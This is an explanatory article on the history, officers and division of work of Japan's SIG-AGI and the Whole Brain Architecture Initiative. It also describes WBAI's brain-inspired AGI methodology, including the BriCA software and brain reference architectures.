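# The relationship between Japan's SIG-AGI and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

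## What are SIG-AGI and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, and where did they come from?

SIG-AGI and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) are two Japanese organisations that promote research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can generalise well and handle a broad range of tasks, as people can, rather than just one. SIG-AGI is a special interest group of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), Japan's learned society for AI. WBAI is a separate non-profit that promotes building AGI by modelling it on the brain. The two were formally established in August and September 2015, and grew out of meetings that a small circle of researchers began to hold in 2013. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher who joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992, has chaired both.

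### The terms

The definition of AGI just given is SIG-AGI's own. The group used it to announce its founding symposium (SIG-AGI, 2015) and used nearly the same words to announce its thirty-second meeting (SIG-AGI, 2026). Three of the people behind the group had earlier emphasized how an AI is designed. In *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence*, Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014) called an AI general if its makers design it to acquire many different skills rather than to do individual tasks. They noted that AI research began with this aim, which proved far harder to achieve than the first researchers expected.

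The opposite of AGI is narrow AI. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who chairs the international AGI Society, explained the difference to a Tokyo audience in September 2015. He said self-driving cars are narrow because people program them for that one problem, whereas a general system could learn to drive a car and also a truck or a motorcycle. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report in the advertising company Dentsu's magazine, Dentsu-ho, covers the talk.

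A JSAI special interest group is a part of the society that works on one subject, with its own chair, secretaries and workshops. JSAI divides these groups into types. SIG-AGI is now a "second type" group (第二種研究会), so JSAI publishes its papers in a free technical report series for groups of that type (JSAI, 2025).

Unlike SIG-AGI, WBAI is a specified non-profit corporation (特定非営利活動法人), a form that a 1998 law created for citizens' groups with a public purpose. Such a corporation is a legal person and may not pay out its surplus to its members. When the newspaper Nikkei described WBAI as an industry-academia body in which the media company Dwango and the University of Tokyo had joined forces, WBAI asserted its independence in a notice, which the link-sharing site Hatena Bookmark reproduces. WBAI acknowledged that its officers had their main jobs at Dwango, the University of Tokyo and national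 institutes such as RIKEN, but said that its own board and steering committee set its policy and that it kept its own accounts.

WBAI is named after the whole brain architecture (WBA) approach, which aims to build human-like AGI from machine learning modules connected like the regions of the brain. In an interview in the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), Yamakawa dated the official definition to discussions in 2014 and 2015 among the researchers who were then founding WBAI. The seminar behind the approach predates that definition.

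### Oxford and a reading group, 2012 to 2013

Much of the early history comes from Naoya Arakawa, who worked in both organisations and wrote yearly English reports on AGI in Japan. In *AGI in Japan, 2016* (2016), he described himself as an insider of WBAI. His dates mostly agree with other people's accounts, but he was writing about his friends' projects and his own.

In *AGI in Japan, 2014* (2014), Arakawa wrote that, as far as he knew, Japan's first public presentation on AGI was a symposium that Fujitsu held in September 2012. Its subject was the technological singularity, the idea that AI will at some point surpass human intelligence and transform society. Yamakawa worked for Fujitsu, but according to Dentsu-ho, he traced his own AGI work in Japan to a different event that year, his visit to AGI-12, the fifth international conference on AGI, which Goertzel chaired in Oxford. The May 2013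 issue of JSAI's journal included a translation of the Fujitsu symposium and a report on the 2012 AGI conferences.

Yamakawa was interested in the brain before Oxford. He and Koji Morikawa of Panasonic ran a session on "brain science and AI" at JSAI's annual convention. In 2013, the session's third year, it had 17 talks, the most so far, and an audience of between 40 and 60 (Yamakawa and Morikawa, 2013). Many of the talks were about measuring brains and using the signals, such as sensors for brain waves or ways to read a person's intentions from a scan, but there was also one on cognitive architecture (the overall design of a mind's components and how they fit together) and one on extracting data for general-purpose AI. So Yamakawa already had a place inside JSAI for brain-inspired work before there was an established AGI group.

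Some JSAI members formed the AGI group to read *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2006 collection, and first met in Tokyo in July 2013. Rafal Rzepka, a researcher at Hokkaido University, arranged for Goertzel to attend the second meeting. In his blog post *AGI Japan Meeting No 2* (2013), Rzepka admitted that this is not usually done in Japan, "but I wanted to surprise the members".

The group kept meeting monthly. A year later, by Arakawa's account in *AGI in Japan, 2014*, it had about 20 members, who read papers on cognitive architectures and were planning their own book. They already called themselves a special interest group, though JSAI had not yet recognised them as one. This reading group became SIG-AGI.

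### The seminar

The other origin is an open seminar series on whole brain architecture (全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会), which held its first session on 19 December 2013. Yamakawa, Yuuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo founded it. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that Matsuo and Ichisugi started the activity, but Dentsu-ho credited all three. Dentsu-ho's English version misprints Yuuji Ichisugi as "Hiroshi Ichisugi" and Ryutaro Ichise (discussed below) as "Ryutaro Ichinose".

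The name "Whole Brain Architecture" was a mild criticism of some other brain-inspired designs. Arakawa placed the new movement squarely within the established research on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, but some of those architectures drew on a single part of the brain, such as the cerebral cortex or the hippocampus. The seminar's organisers wanted to draw on the whole brain, which they thought was the quickest way to AGI.

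Where the reading group had 20 people, the seminar drew crowds. Ichisugi (2022), in *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会*, his slides for the thirty-seventh session, listed the first nine with rough attendance:

| Session | Date | Theme | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2013 | Purpose of the series | 100 |
| 2 | January 2014 | Cerebral cortex and deep learning | 250 |
| 3 | April 2014 | Hippocampus and SLAM (how a robot maps a place while locating itself in it) | 200 |
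| 4 | June 2014 | Kansai edition, for the region around Osaka | 100 |
| 5 | July 2014 | Decision-making | 200 |
| 6 | July 2014 | Integrated architecture | 170 |
| 7 | September 2014 | Emotion | 200 |
| 8 | November 2014 | Learning from time series | 200 |
| 9 | February 2015 | Representation learning | 200 |

Arakawa called the seminars monthly, but nine sessions in fifteen months is closer to one every seven weeks. His figure of about 200 people for the Tokyo sessions is well supported.

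Several sessions paired a brain region or mental function with machine learning that might reproduce it, and the organisers invited speakers from both fields. At the session on cortex and deep learning, Ichisugi spoke alongside a researcher from the University of Tsukuba and one from the start-up Preferred Infrastructure.

Two other people on Ichisugi's list matter to later events. Koichi Takahashi, of the national research institute RIKEN, planned the Kansai session. Ichise, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, spoke at the sixth session. He was by then Yamakawa's partner on the AGI side, so the two lines of work were never completely separate.

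### JSAI gives AGI an issue of its journal

In May 2014 the society's journal ran a special feature titled "Introduction to the artificial general intelligence". Yamakawa and Ichise wrote the editors' introduction and the closing report, which covered the activities of the AGI meeting in Japan. The contents list in JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3* (2014) names most of the reading group's circle. Arakawa and Rzepka reported on the 2013 AGI conference. Ichise, Rzepka and Yamakawa helped translate "Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence", a long survey by Goertzel and eleven others. Goertzel contributed an overview of the field. The issue also included an introduction to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that could in theory cope with any environment, and an essay on the year 2045 by Takuya Matsuda, whose popular book had introduced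 many Japanese readers to the singularity.

None of the feature's eight titles mentions the brain, although Yamakawa, one of its two editors, had helped start the WBA seminar five months earlier. He seems to have distinguished AGI as a subject from WBA as one approach to achieving it.

The two did meet in public the same month, at JSAI's annual convention. A two-part session on AGI drew over 50 of the convention's thousand or more attendees, by Arakawa's count. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise presented their survey of the whole field there. Also at the convention, Ichisugi (2014) argued in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence* that working out the architecture of the whole human brain was a promising way to reach AGI. He wanted AGI to automate work in a country with an ageing population and few births, and he thought its risks called for regulation.

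All this was still volunteer work. In July 2014 Arakawa described AGI research in Japan as grass-roots, without major funding from the government or large companies. That began to change within months, when Dwango's chairman attended a WBA seminar and the company recruited Yamakawa to direct a new AI laboratory.

### August and September 2015

WBAI came first. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) dates its founding to August 2015 and gives its purpose as supporting research that aims at AI with human-like cognitive abilities by studying the architecture of the entire brain. Other people were to do much of the building. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that WBAI wanted development to be open and shared, so that AGI would become a public good rather than somebody's property.

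WBAI's founders are less clear than the seminar's. Dentsu-ho wrote that the seminar group itself had incorporated as a non-profit, but the evidence does not quite establish that the seminar's founders, Ichisugi, Matsuo and Yamakawa, all founded WBAI too. Yamakawa was certainly a founder. He chaired WBAI, and his interviewers at the Future of Life Institute credited him with starting it, though he said several researchers took part in the founding.

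Takahashi was very probably another. He was not one of the seminar's three founders, but he was vice-chair of WBAI almost from the beginning. A post by him on Hatena Bookmark identifies him as vice-chair and discusses Google's machine learning software TensorFlow as something new, which dates the post to around November 2015. In it he compared TensorFlow with BriCA, WBAI's own software platform for connecting machine learning modules.

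Matsuo is a reasonable guess for the University of Tokyo officer mentioned in WBAI's reply to Nikkei. The only evidence for Ichisugi is his part in the seminar, which continued after WBAI was founded. WBAI was still running it every other month in 2017.

SIG-AGI followed in September, when JSAI officially recognised the group, which had begun as a reading circle. Dentsu-ho named Yamakawa and Ichise as the main people behind it. Yamakawa became chair and Ichise chief secretary, and they held a free founding symposium on the morning of 30 September at the National Institute of Informatics, where Ichise worked.

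SIG-AGI explained in its invitation that Japan needed a body to support AGI research. Such research was picking up, it said, mainly in Europe and America, and advances in deep learning had made a goal long thought too difficult worth investing in. SIG-AGI did not mention the brain in the invitation or commit itself to a particular method. On paper, then, the two organisations had different jobs from the first month, with SIG-AGI supporting the whole field and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative promoting one approach within it.

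The programme lasted an hour and three quarters. Yamakawa opened it, Goertzel had an hour for his keynote, "The Value of Embodiment for Artificial General Intelligence", and Ichise took fifteen minutes to describe the state of AGI research before a short discussion. Goertzel planned to discuss how much an AGI needs a rich and capable body, compare robots with bodies in virtual worlds, and present an architecture for connecting early AGI systems to robots. He also planned to give examples of perception and action guiding abstract thought.

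The day before, Yamakawa and Goertzel had appeared together at a larger event, on the singularity, which the magazine WIRED Japan held in Tokyo for an audience of more than 600. According to Dentsu-ho, Yamakawa said there that 2015 was the year AGI gained momentum worldwide, citing GoodAI in the Czech Republic, nnaisense in Switzerland, Google's DeepMind, and his own WBAI, which was then about a month old.

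## Who runs the two bodies, and how do they divide the work?

Yamakawa has chaired both organisations since 2015, and Arakawa has worked in both for nearly as long. Most other officers have belonged to only one.

### The officers

SIG-AGI listed its officers' names at the bottom of the invitation to its founding symposium and the notices for its nineteenth (SIG-AGI, 2021) and thirty-second (SIG-AGI, 2026) meetings.

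| Office | September 2015 | November 2021 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Hiroshi Yamakawa (Dwango AI Laboratory) | Hiroshi Yamakawa (WBAI) | Hiroshi Yamakawa (WBAI) |
| Chief secretary | Ryutaro Ichise (National Institute of Informatics) | Ryutaro Ichise (National Institute of Informatics) | Rafal Rzepka (Hokkaido University) |
| Secretaries | Naoya Arakawa (Dwango AI Laboratory); Satoru Shimada (ZMP) | Naoya Arakawa (WBAI); Satoru Shimada (Aerosense); Rafal Rzepka (Hokkaido University) | Naoya Arakawa (WBAI); Satoru Shimada (Aerosense); Kotaro Funakoshi (Institute of Science Tokyo) |

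Of the four original officers, only Ichise had left by 2026. Rzepka replaced him sometime after November 2021. Shimada came from industry, first at the robotics company ZMP and then at the drone company Aerosense. Funakoshi is the newest of the five, and his university hosted the March 2026 meeting.

At WBAI, Yamakawa is chair, and Takahashi was vice-chair by late 2015. In his slides for a conference talk, *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Arakawa (2019) described WBAI as his workplace. Yamakawa, Fukawa and Tawatsuji (2024) reported on WBAI's research to its supporters in *2024年5月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告*, on a crowdfunding page. Ayako Fukawa is a member of WBAI, and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji is a lecturer at Waseda University. Neither has been listed as a SIG-AGI officer.

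In the other direction, there is no sign that Ichise, Rzepka, Shimada or Funakoshi has held office in WBAI.

Takahashi belongs to WBAI, and his biography in *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's programme for a public forum on AI governance, also describes him as an expert committee member of SIG-AGI. He is in none of SIG-AGI's three lists, so the group evidently leaves some committee members out of its notices. Matsuo is not in the lists either, but that is weak evidence that he is outside the group. His place in WBAI is also uncertain.

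Three people therefore have a role in both bodies: Yamakawa, Arakawa and Takahashi. Yamakawa and Arakawa seem to have identified more with WBAI. Yamakawa's biography in the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) lists him as chair of WBAI and chief editor of JSAI's journal, but not as chair of SIG-AGI. He does not mention SIG-AGI in a longer profile on an online forum either. Arakawa called himself an insider of WBAI in his 2016 report and in *AGI in Japan, 2017* (2017), but did not mention in either that he was also a secretary of SIG-AGI.

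### The Dwango AI Laboratory

In 2015 both men worked at the Dwango AI Laboratory, which Yamakawa founded in 2014 and directed until March 2019. The laboratory employed two of SIG-AGI's first four officers and provided WBAI's office.

SIG-AGI's administration was elsewhere, with its contact address at Ichise's institute in 2015 and still there in 2021. Dwango therefore provided people to both bodies, but premises only to WBAI.

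Arakawa described the laboratory as "affiliated" with WBAI. In April 2017, the Future of Life Institute asked Yamakawa how the non-profit's role differed from his commercial work, and he said that WBAI helped promote research and development on whole brain architecture as a whole. Presumably the laboratory did its own research, while WBAI encouraged research across the field.

The laboratory closed in March 2019 because its parent company was in a slump. WBAI had to move, and Garm, a start-up working on AGI and robotics, lent it an office. SIG-AGI had no office at Dwango, so it did not have to move.

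Beside Yamakawa's and Arakawa's names, the table changes from "Dwango AI Laboratory" to "WBAI", probably because they had lost an employer in this closure and gave their remaining affiliation. The change is the most misleading feature of the table because it could look as if WBAI had taken over a group that a company used to run.

Yamakawa had other affiliations he could have given in SIG-AGI's notices, so using WBAI's name was a choice. *Dr. Hiroshi Yamakawa*, a CV from his Dwango years, lists six posts at universities and research institutes. *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021), a University of Tokyo press release on his work, lists two positions for him at that university and one at RIKEN, besides WBAI. His choice of WBAI's name is weak evidence of who controls the group.

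### Different jobs

JSAI's *Special interest groups* (2016), a web page that the society updated in May 2026, defines SIG-AGI's subject as every aspect of AGI, "from technology for artificial general intelligence, to its impacts on society". JSAI names no preferred method for the group, whereas WBAI exists to promote a particular one.

Their legal positions differ just as much. SIG-AGI belongs to JSAI, a society with about 5,100 regular members and 950 student members. It is a "type 2" group, and JSAI lets the organisers of such groups run them autonomously so that they can keep up with a fast-moving field. WBAI is a corporation with its own board and does not answer to any learned society.

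SIG-AGI can operate on a small budget, and it charges nothing for its meetings. JSAI (2026), the society's annual report, puts spending on the meetings of all its special interest groups at 4.7 million yen for the year to March 2026. JSAI had thirty such groups that year, so an equal split would have given each less than 160,000 yen. The society's annual convention cost more than 100 million yen.

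WBAI has to raise its own money. One attempt, a monthly crowdfunding appeal that ran from October 2022 to October 2025, raised little and ended with seven supporters. Help in kind, such as the offices provided by Dwango and then Garm, was probably worth more.

SIG-AGI holds about three meetings a year, where researchers present work to one another, and JSAI publishes the papers promptly. All ten papers from the thirty-first meeting, collected in JSAI's *第31回汎用人工知能研究会* (2025), carry the date of the meeting. SIG-AGI also has a Facebook group, which had more than 2,000 members by December 2017, according to *AGI in Japan, 2017*.

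WBAI has put more of its effort into drawing people to its approach. It has run public seminars and hackathons and put up prize money. In 2019 it promoted the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which software agents took the kind of tests that psychologists give animals. People at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence organised the contest, and $4,000 of its $32,000 in prizes was a "WBA Prize" for the most biologically plausible entry.

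JSAI and WBAI give separate awards that are both called the Incentive Award in English. JSAI gives its award to about 5% of the papers from all its special interest groups. For the year to March 2026, one of the 24 winners was a SIG-AGI paper that Funakoshi co-wrote, on a model that generates language and actions together.

WBAI's award is for brain-inspired AGI. Yamakawa's *Calling for Applications* invited entries for the 2025 round from any person, team or organisation, and offered the winner a certificate and 50,000 yen. WBAI has interpreted "brain-inspired" fairly broadly. Sun Yuwei won in 2023 for algorithms that draw on global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain share information through a common "workspace". Matthew Crosby and Benjamin Beyret won in 2020 for virtual environments that test animal intelligence.

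A researcher who thinks the brain is a poor guide to AGI can present at SIG-AGI but has little to gain from WBAI. SIG-AGI's March 2026 meeting included a talk on using language models to train people for job interviews and another, from a law firm, on certifying AGI.

The division of work is less clear on social questions, which WBAI has also taken up. According to WBAI notices on Hatena Bookmark, it helped translate into Japanese the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017. It also announced a seminar for March 2020 on the end of biological evolution and the world after the singularity. The seminar grew out of a social media post in which Yamakawa suggested that evolution through diversity and local competition might be reaching its limits.

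Neither organisation seems to have set out this division of labour in writing. SIG-AGI's founding invitation and WBAI's mission statement each describe only their own organisation. The division is an inference from what each has done over ten years, but a fairly safe one, because the purposes stated in those two documents suggest the same division.

### WBAI turns to hobbyists

WBAI came to favor hackathons because of a change of plan in 2016. Arakawa described the change in *AGI in Japan, 2016*, and he is the only source for the reasons behind it.

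In 2015 WBAI was looking for research partners around the world because it could not find enough in Japan. It also lacked software, including virtual environments in which AI agents could learn. In April 2016 the Dwango laboratory held a hackathon on one such environment, Life in Silico, and about 150 people took part.

In 2015, people in WBAI and SIG-AGI talked with AGI researchers overseas about founding a non-profit to counter the development of AGI by large companies such as Google. OpenAI then launched with the same aim, and Arakawa supposed that this had ended the plan. This is one of the few times he described people from both bodies pursuing the same plan.

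DeepMind caused more alarm because WBAI had been planning for the long term, and its people now worried that DeepMind would reach AGI much sooner by a somewhat similar route. Arakawa wrote a memo on how DeepMind might do so by 2018. He wrote that WBAI "veered" as a result.

WBAI turned to hobbyist engineers and researchers after the April hackathon showed their potential. In July 2016 it held another hackathon, on deep predictive coding networks, which learn by predicting their next input. It also created a community of developers and named it SIG-WBA. The name is unfortunate because it suggests a JSAI group like SIG-AGI, but none of the thirty groups in JSAI's latest annual report has that name.

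The 2018 scenario did not come true, and it was probably never the general view within WBAI. In April 2017 Yamakawa said that the people involved in WBAI had, on average, predicted human-level AGI for 2030.

Arakawa acknowledged that the change had left problems unsolved. Google, OpenAI and GoodAI were releasing their own learning environments, and WBAI needed people just to try them out. He thought the more important problem was that WBAI still had no basic architecture, modelled on the brain's wiring, to put at the centre of its approach. Without one, it would struggle to attract researchers or engineers anywhere.

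### Does WBAI do research?

By 2019 that missing architecture had become WBAI's main technical project, so it is rather odd that Arakawa wrote on a slide for a talk that October, "Basically, we do not conduct R&D," adding that WBAI promotes and supports it. The next slide was headed "Current R&D Focus" and described WBAI's work on a reference architecture, a circuit diagram of the brain that would also serve as a design for AGI.

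His earlier writing does not fit the statement well either. In 2016, Arakawa and Yamakawa counted developing software platforms among WBAI's own research and development activities.

Designing a common architecture for a whole field is research by most people's standards, and it needs a lot of neuroscience. A charitable reading is that Arakawa had a narrower kind of research in mind. WBAI made plans and tools and left others to build AI systems with them, so in that sense he was roughly right, and his word "basically" allows for exceptions.

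The division of work is hard to trace partly because the same people could do the same work under different institutions' names. In September 2021 Yamakawa published a standard method for turning knowledge of the brain into software specifications. The University of Tokyo announced it as research from its medical school, where he was a visiting researcher, and listed WBAI only among his other affiliations. Counting WBAI's research by the institution named on each paper would therefore miss some of it.

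After that, WBAI more openly described its own work as research. From October 2022, Yamakawa and colleagues sent their crowdfunding supporters regular updates, 35 by October 2025, and the one for May 2024 is titled "WBAI research and development progress report". Arakawa's statement understated WBAI's research role in 2019 and is now out of date. WBAI may have changed partly because the loss of the Dwango laboratory left it without an affiliated laboratory to do the research it wanted to promote.

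### The AI Alignment Network

Yamakawa and Takahashi also work together in a third organisation, the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit founded in 2023. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Takahashi, who was vice-chair in 2015, chairs ALIGN, and Yamakawa is a director.

Takahashi explained the need for ALIGN at the June 2024 forum in Yokohama, where the speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He argued that Japan had discussed AI governance since 2014, but mainly with immediate risks in mind, and that few Japanese researchers worked on the long-term risks of more capable AI. ALIGN was meant to help build a community of researchers and practitioners to work on those risks.

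In a forum comment, Yamakawa attributed Japan's reticence about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) partly to the language barrier, a habit of not contradicting one's superiors, and an optimism about AI that he traced to polytheism and friendly robots in anime. In 2017 he had spoken more favorably of that tradition, telling the Future of Life Institute that Japanese culture draws only a faint line between people and robots, and that new combinations of humans and AI would improve humanity's chances of survival. But he also said in that interview that it was not at all too early to work on AI safety.

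He has since also listed ALIGN as an affiliation at JSAI. In March 2026 he chaired SIG-AGI as a representative of WBAI. Three months later, he presented a paper on the conditions under which things persist, in the session *AI and Society* (2026) at the society's annual convention, and gave his affiliations as the University of Tokyo and the AI Alignment Network.

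## What is the whole brain architecture approach?

The plan to build AGI from machine learning modules connected like the regions of the brain depends on several assumptions about the brain. Its developers wrote these assumptions down in 2015, a few months before they founded WBAI.

### The central hypothesis

In *Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, a paper for JSAI's 2015 convention, Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues proposed that the brain works by combining machine learners, each with a well-defined function. If so, people could build a machine with general intelligence, at or above human level, by combining artificial learners in the same way. They called this the central hypothesis of WBA, made testing it the project's main mission, and broke it into three parts.

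The first part is that the brain consists of computationally separate modules. Anatomists find distinct units at several scales, from whole organs such as the hippocampus down to areas within them, and Takahashi and colleagues assumed that these units also compute separately. This is not obvious from the brain's wiring. The cerebral cortex has about 200 million microcolumns (small vertical clusters of neurons), each connected to roughly 60,000 others. If the connections were random, a signal could get from almost any column to any other in two steps, since 60,000 times 60,000 is far more than 200 million.

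Next, they assumed that a known machine learning algorithm could reproduce what each unit does. For this to work, a single principle would have to describe a unit's behaviour without listing every neuron and connection in it. They said this was not self-evident. They also allowed for new algorithms, as long as somebody invented them before the architecture was finished.

The last part concerns what happens when the learners are joined. What a single learner does seems different in kind from human thought, and Takahashi and colleagues did not find it self-evident that adding more learners would close the gap. They had some grounds for hope. A neuron that fires only when two others fire together does something neither of them does alone. Other researchers had recently connected an image recognition network to a language network to make a system that wrote captions for pictures, though this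 joined only two learners.

They were more confident about deep learning. They thought it had essentially solved the classic problems of AI, such as how symbols get their meaning, and so had removed the largest obstacle to human-level AGI. This was a bold claim for 2015, and an awkward one for them, because if true, it meant deep learning had also removed that obstacle for people who were not copying the brain.

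### BriCA, the software for joining modules

Takahashi and colleagues wanted to test the hypothesis by building a system based on it, which they expected to take about a decade. They needed software that could run many different learners together, so they wrote BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture).

A BriCA module has input ports, output ports, an internal state and a set interval between updates. Developers connect the output port of one module to the input port of another, and a scheduler tells each module when to run. Each update has three phases:

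1. The module copies the current values from the outputs connected to it.
2. It calculates new results and a new internal state from those inputs and its old state, and keeps the results in a temporary store.
3. It releases the results to its output ports.

Because results stay in the temporary store until the third phase, many modules can calculate at once without interfering with one another. The modules always exchange lists of numbers, which represent the firing rates of neurons. This common format makes it possible to connect quite different learners.

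The first version did little to test the hypothesis. In its demonstration, a port of CITTA, an agent architecture from Yamakawa's 1990s work, explored a maze. One module did all of the agent's main processing, so the demonstration showed that the software ran, but not that joined learners gain new abilities. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledged that they still needed examples with two learners, and preferably three or more, arranged as in the brain.

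They also foresaw that when one module learns, its outputs change, which can disrupt other modules that had adapted to the old outputs. They wanted BriCA to let users train modules in a planned order because the lower visual areas seem to settle first in the developing brain.

### From anatomy to a specification

BriCA could connect modules but did not specify which ones to build, a problem that worried Arakawa in 2016. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) sets out a method for solving this problem. Few people know both neuroscience and software engineering well, so the method divides the work. People who understand the brain write a specification, the brain reference architecture (BRA), and programmers who may know little about the brain build software from it.

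The specification starts with the anatomy. Yamakawa chose a level of detail between a map of large regions such as "hippocampus", which is too coarse to reproduce what the brain does, and the chemistry inside each neuron, which would make the design unmanageable. His smallest unit is the "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of the same type in the same region. A receiving neuron can chemically recognise the type of neuron contacting it, so it makes sense for software to treat the signal from such a group as a single variable.

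Designers record the circuits and the nerve fibres between them in a diagram called the brain information flow (BIF). For each circuit, they note details including the neurotransmitter, the number of cells, the species and the source of the information. The species matters because data on people are incomplete. The diagram uses mainly human data for the neocortex but relies heavily on data from monkeys and rodents elsewhere, a mixture Yamakawa called "chimeric".

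The next task is to work out what the circuits do. Neuroscientists usually look for neural activity that tracks something in the outside world, such as an animal's location, but such clear matches are hard to find in most of the brain. Yamakawa's alternative is the structure-constrained interface decomposition (SCID) method. The designer picks a region and its overall function, and checks that some set of components could turn the region's inputs into its outputs. The designer then lists as many ways as possible to divide the function among the region's circuits, and rejects those that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

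A division that is not rejected becomes a hypothetical component diagram (HCD), which shows software components and the signals between them. The brain may not work the way an HCD shows, and WBAI's database can hold HCDs that contradict each other.

### An example: the basal ganglia

Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help an animal to choose actions. The function to divide up is learning from reward, and the model is a standard one in machine learning called actor-critic. The "critic" learns how much reward to expect in each situation, and the "actor" chooses what to do. Both learn from the temporal difference (TD) error, which in its usual form is

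δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the reward expected in the old situation, V(s′) is the reward expected in the new one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected.

The specification describes brain structures by their computational roles, so a programmer can work from it without knowing the anatomy. One part of the striatum becomes the component that calculates the value of actions, and the substantia nigra pars compacta, which produces dopamine, becomes the one that calculates the TD error. The dopamine pathway becomes the line that carries this error to the other components.

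To build the program, developers would first write every component as fixed rules, then replace the components with learners one at a time. Yamakawa recommended this because learners often behave differently from what their designers imagined, and this problem grows quickly when several are connected.

Evaluators then check whether the specification agrees with neuroscience and whether the software agrees with the specification. For the basal ganglia, the second check could cover whether the program's structure matches the map, whether the error component does its job at the right moments, whether its activity rises and falls with that of real dopamine neurons, and whether the program learns its task. Yamakawa also suggested disabling a component and comparing the result with a brain disorder. Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine neurons die, would be an obvious choice.

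Yamakawa adapted this example from a 2008 paper by the neuroscientists Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Yael Niv, so the answer was already known. The example illustrates the format but gives little evidence of whether SCID can find unknown functions. A better test is the method's first use, in which Fukawa and colleagues (2020) identified the part of the entorhinal cortex responsible for path integration, the ability to track one's position from one's own movements.

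These steps produce a program for only one task. A later stage, merging, is supposed to provide generality. Two programs written for different tasks may each contain a version of the same brain circuit, and developers can use the shared map to find the corresponding components. They can then keep the more faithful version or design a new one that combines the strengths of both. In 2021 merging was only a plan, although the claim to be building AGI depends on it more than on any other part of the method.

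### How it differs from brain emulation and from Ichisugi's design

The whole brain architecture approach is different from whole brain emulation, despite the similar name. Max Schons, who led a report on emulation, described it in the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* as "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior". According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, emulation requires recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and modelling the brain digitally from those data.

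According to Brain/MINDS's *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* (2025), an international team used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cerebral cortex down to single cells, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses.

An accurate enough emulation might work even if nobody understood why. WBA developers need far less data, but have to guess what each circuit is for. Yamakawa thought that emulation might well succeed one day, but that nobody could yet observe a whole brain in enough detail or connect such observations to working principles.

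Ichisugi, who helped found the WBA seminar, has his own brain-inspired design, which he, Takahashi and colleagues describe in *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture*. The set of behaviour rules at its centre corresponds to the prefrontal cortex. The system learns these rules by itself, and they control the other components, which include a register of subgoals and memories for events and facts. The team had tested the individual techniques and expected to be able to integrate them.

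This is one small team's theory of how the brain works, whereas BRA is a format in which many people can record competing theories. A single theory is easier to finish, but it depends more on its author. According to the slides for the talk *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* (2025), Ichisugi planned to retire at the end of that fiscal year.

### Progress since 2021

Yamakawa gave four milestones on the way to AGI. The first three were a map of the wiring of almost the whole brain, a matching functional diagram, and integrated software that covers almost the whole brain. In the fourth, researchers would run that software in virtual environments and search for AGI while neuroscience kept refining the constraints. He admitted that something might still be missing after all the parts worked together, but he expected that it would then be clear what was missing.

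The University of Tokyo expected data to build up quickly if more people adopted the method. WBAI's researchers kept planning, and Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2023) presented a roadmap to SIG-AGI in *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development*. Progress has been slow compared with the 2021 milestones.

The wiring map, the first milestone, was still unfinished in 2024, three years after the method was published. Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) argued in *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* that covering the whole brain would require software that automatically extracts anatomy from the neuroscience literature, and they proposed a plan for developing it.

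WBAI has tried to recruit more contributors through its International Whole Brain Architecture Workshops. The first, held online in July 2024, had four talks and a tutorial and drew over 100 participants, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *[Call for Data & Paper] 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). WBAI held the second in Tokyo and online in February 2025, and offered to peer-review BRA data and publish it on its own editorial system. The third was part of ICONIP, an international conference on neural networks, in Okinawa in November 2025. APNNS's *ICONIP 2025 Program Booklet* (2025) also lists a three-hour tutorial on BRA design by Tawatsuji, Yamakawa and Yudai Suzuki.

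The workshops have mostly produced specifications for small pieces of the brain. One data paper from the first workshop, listed in the University of Tokyo's *Publications*, covers part of CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus, and its surroundings. These specifications are useful for the functional diagram, but much of the brain remains to be covered. In *Brain Reference Architecture Integration of Hippocampal Formation and Amygdala*, Taniguchi, Fujii and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers had built architectures for regions whose functions are relatively clear. They combined two of these, for spatial cognition and fear, aiming to make a robot's navigation respond to emotion, but had not yet built the computational model.

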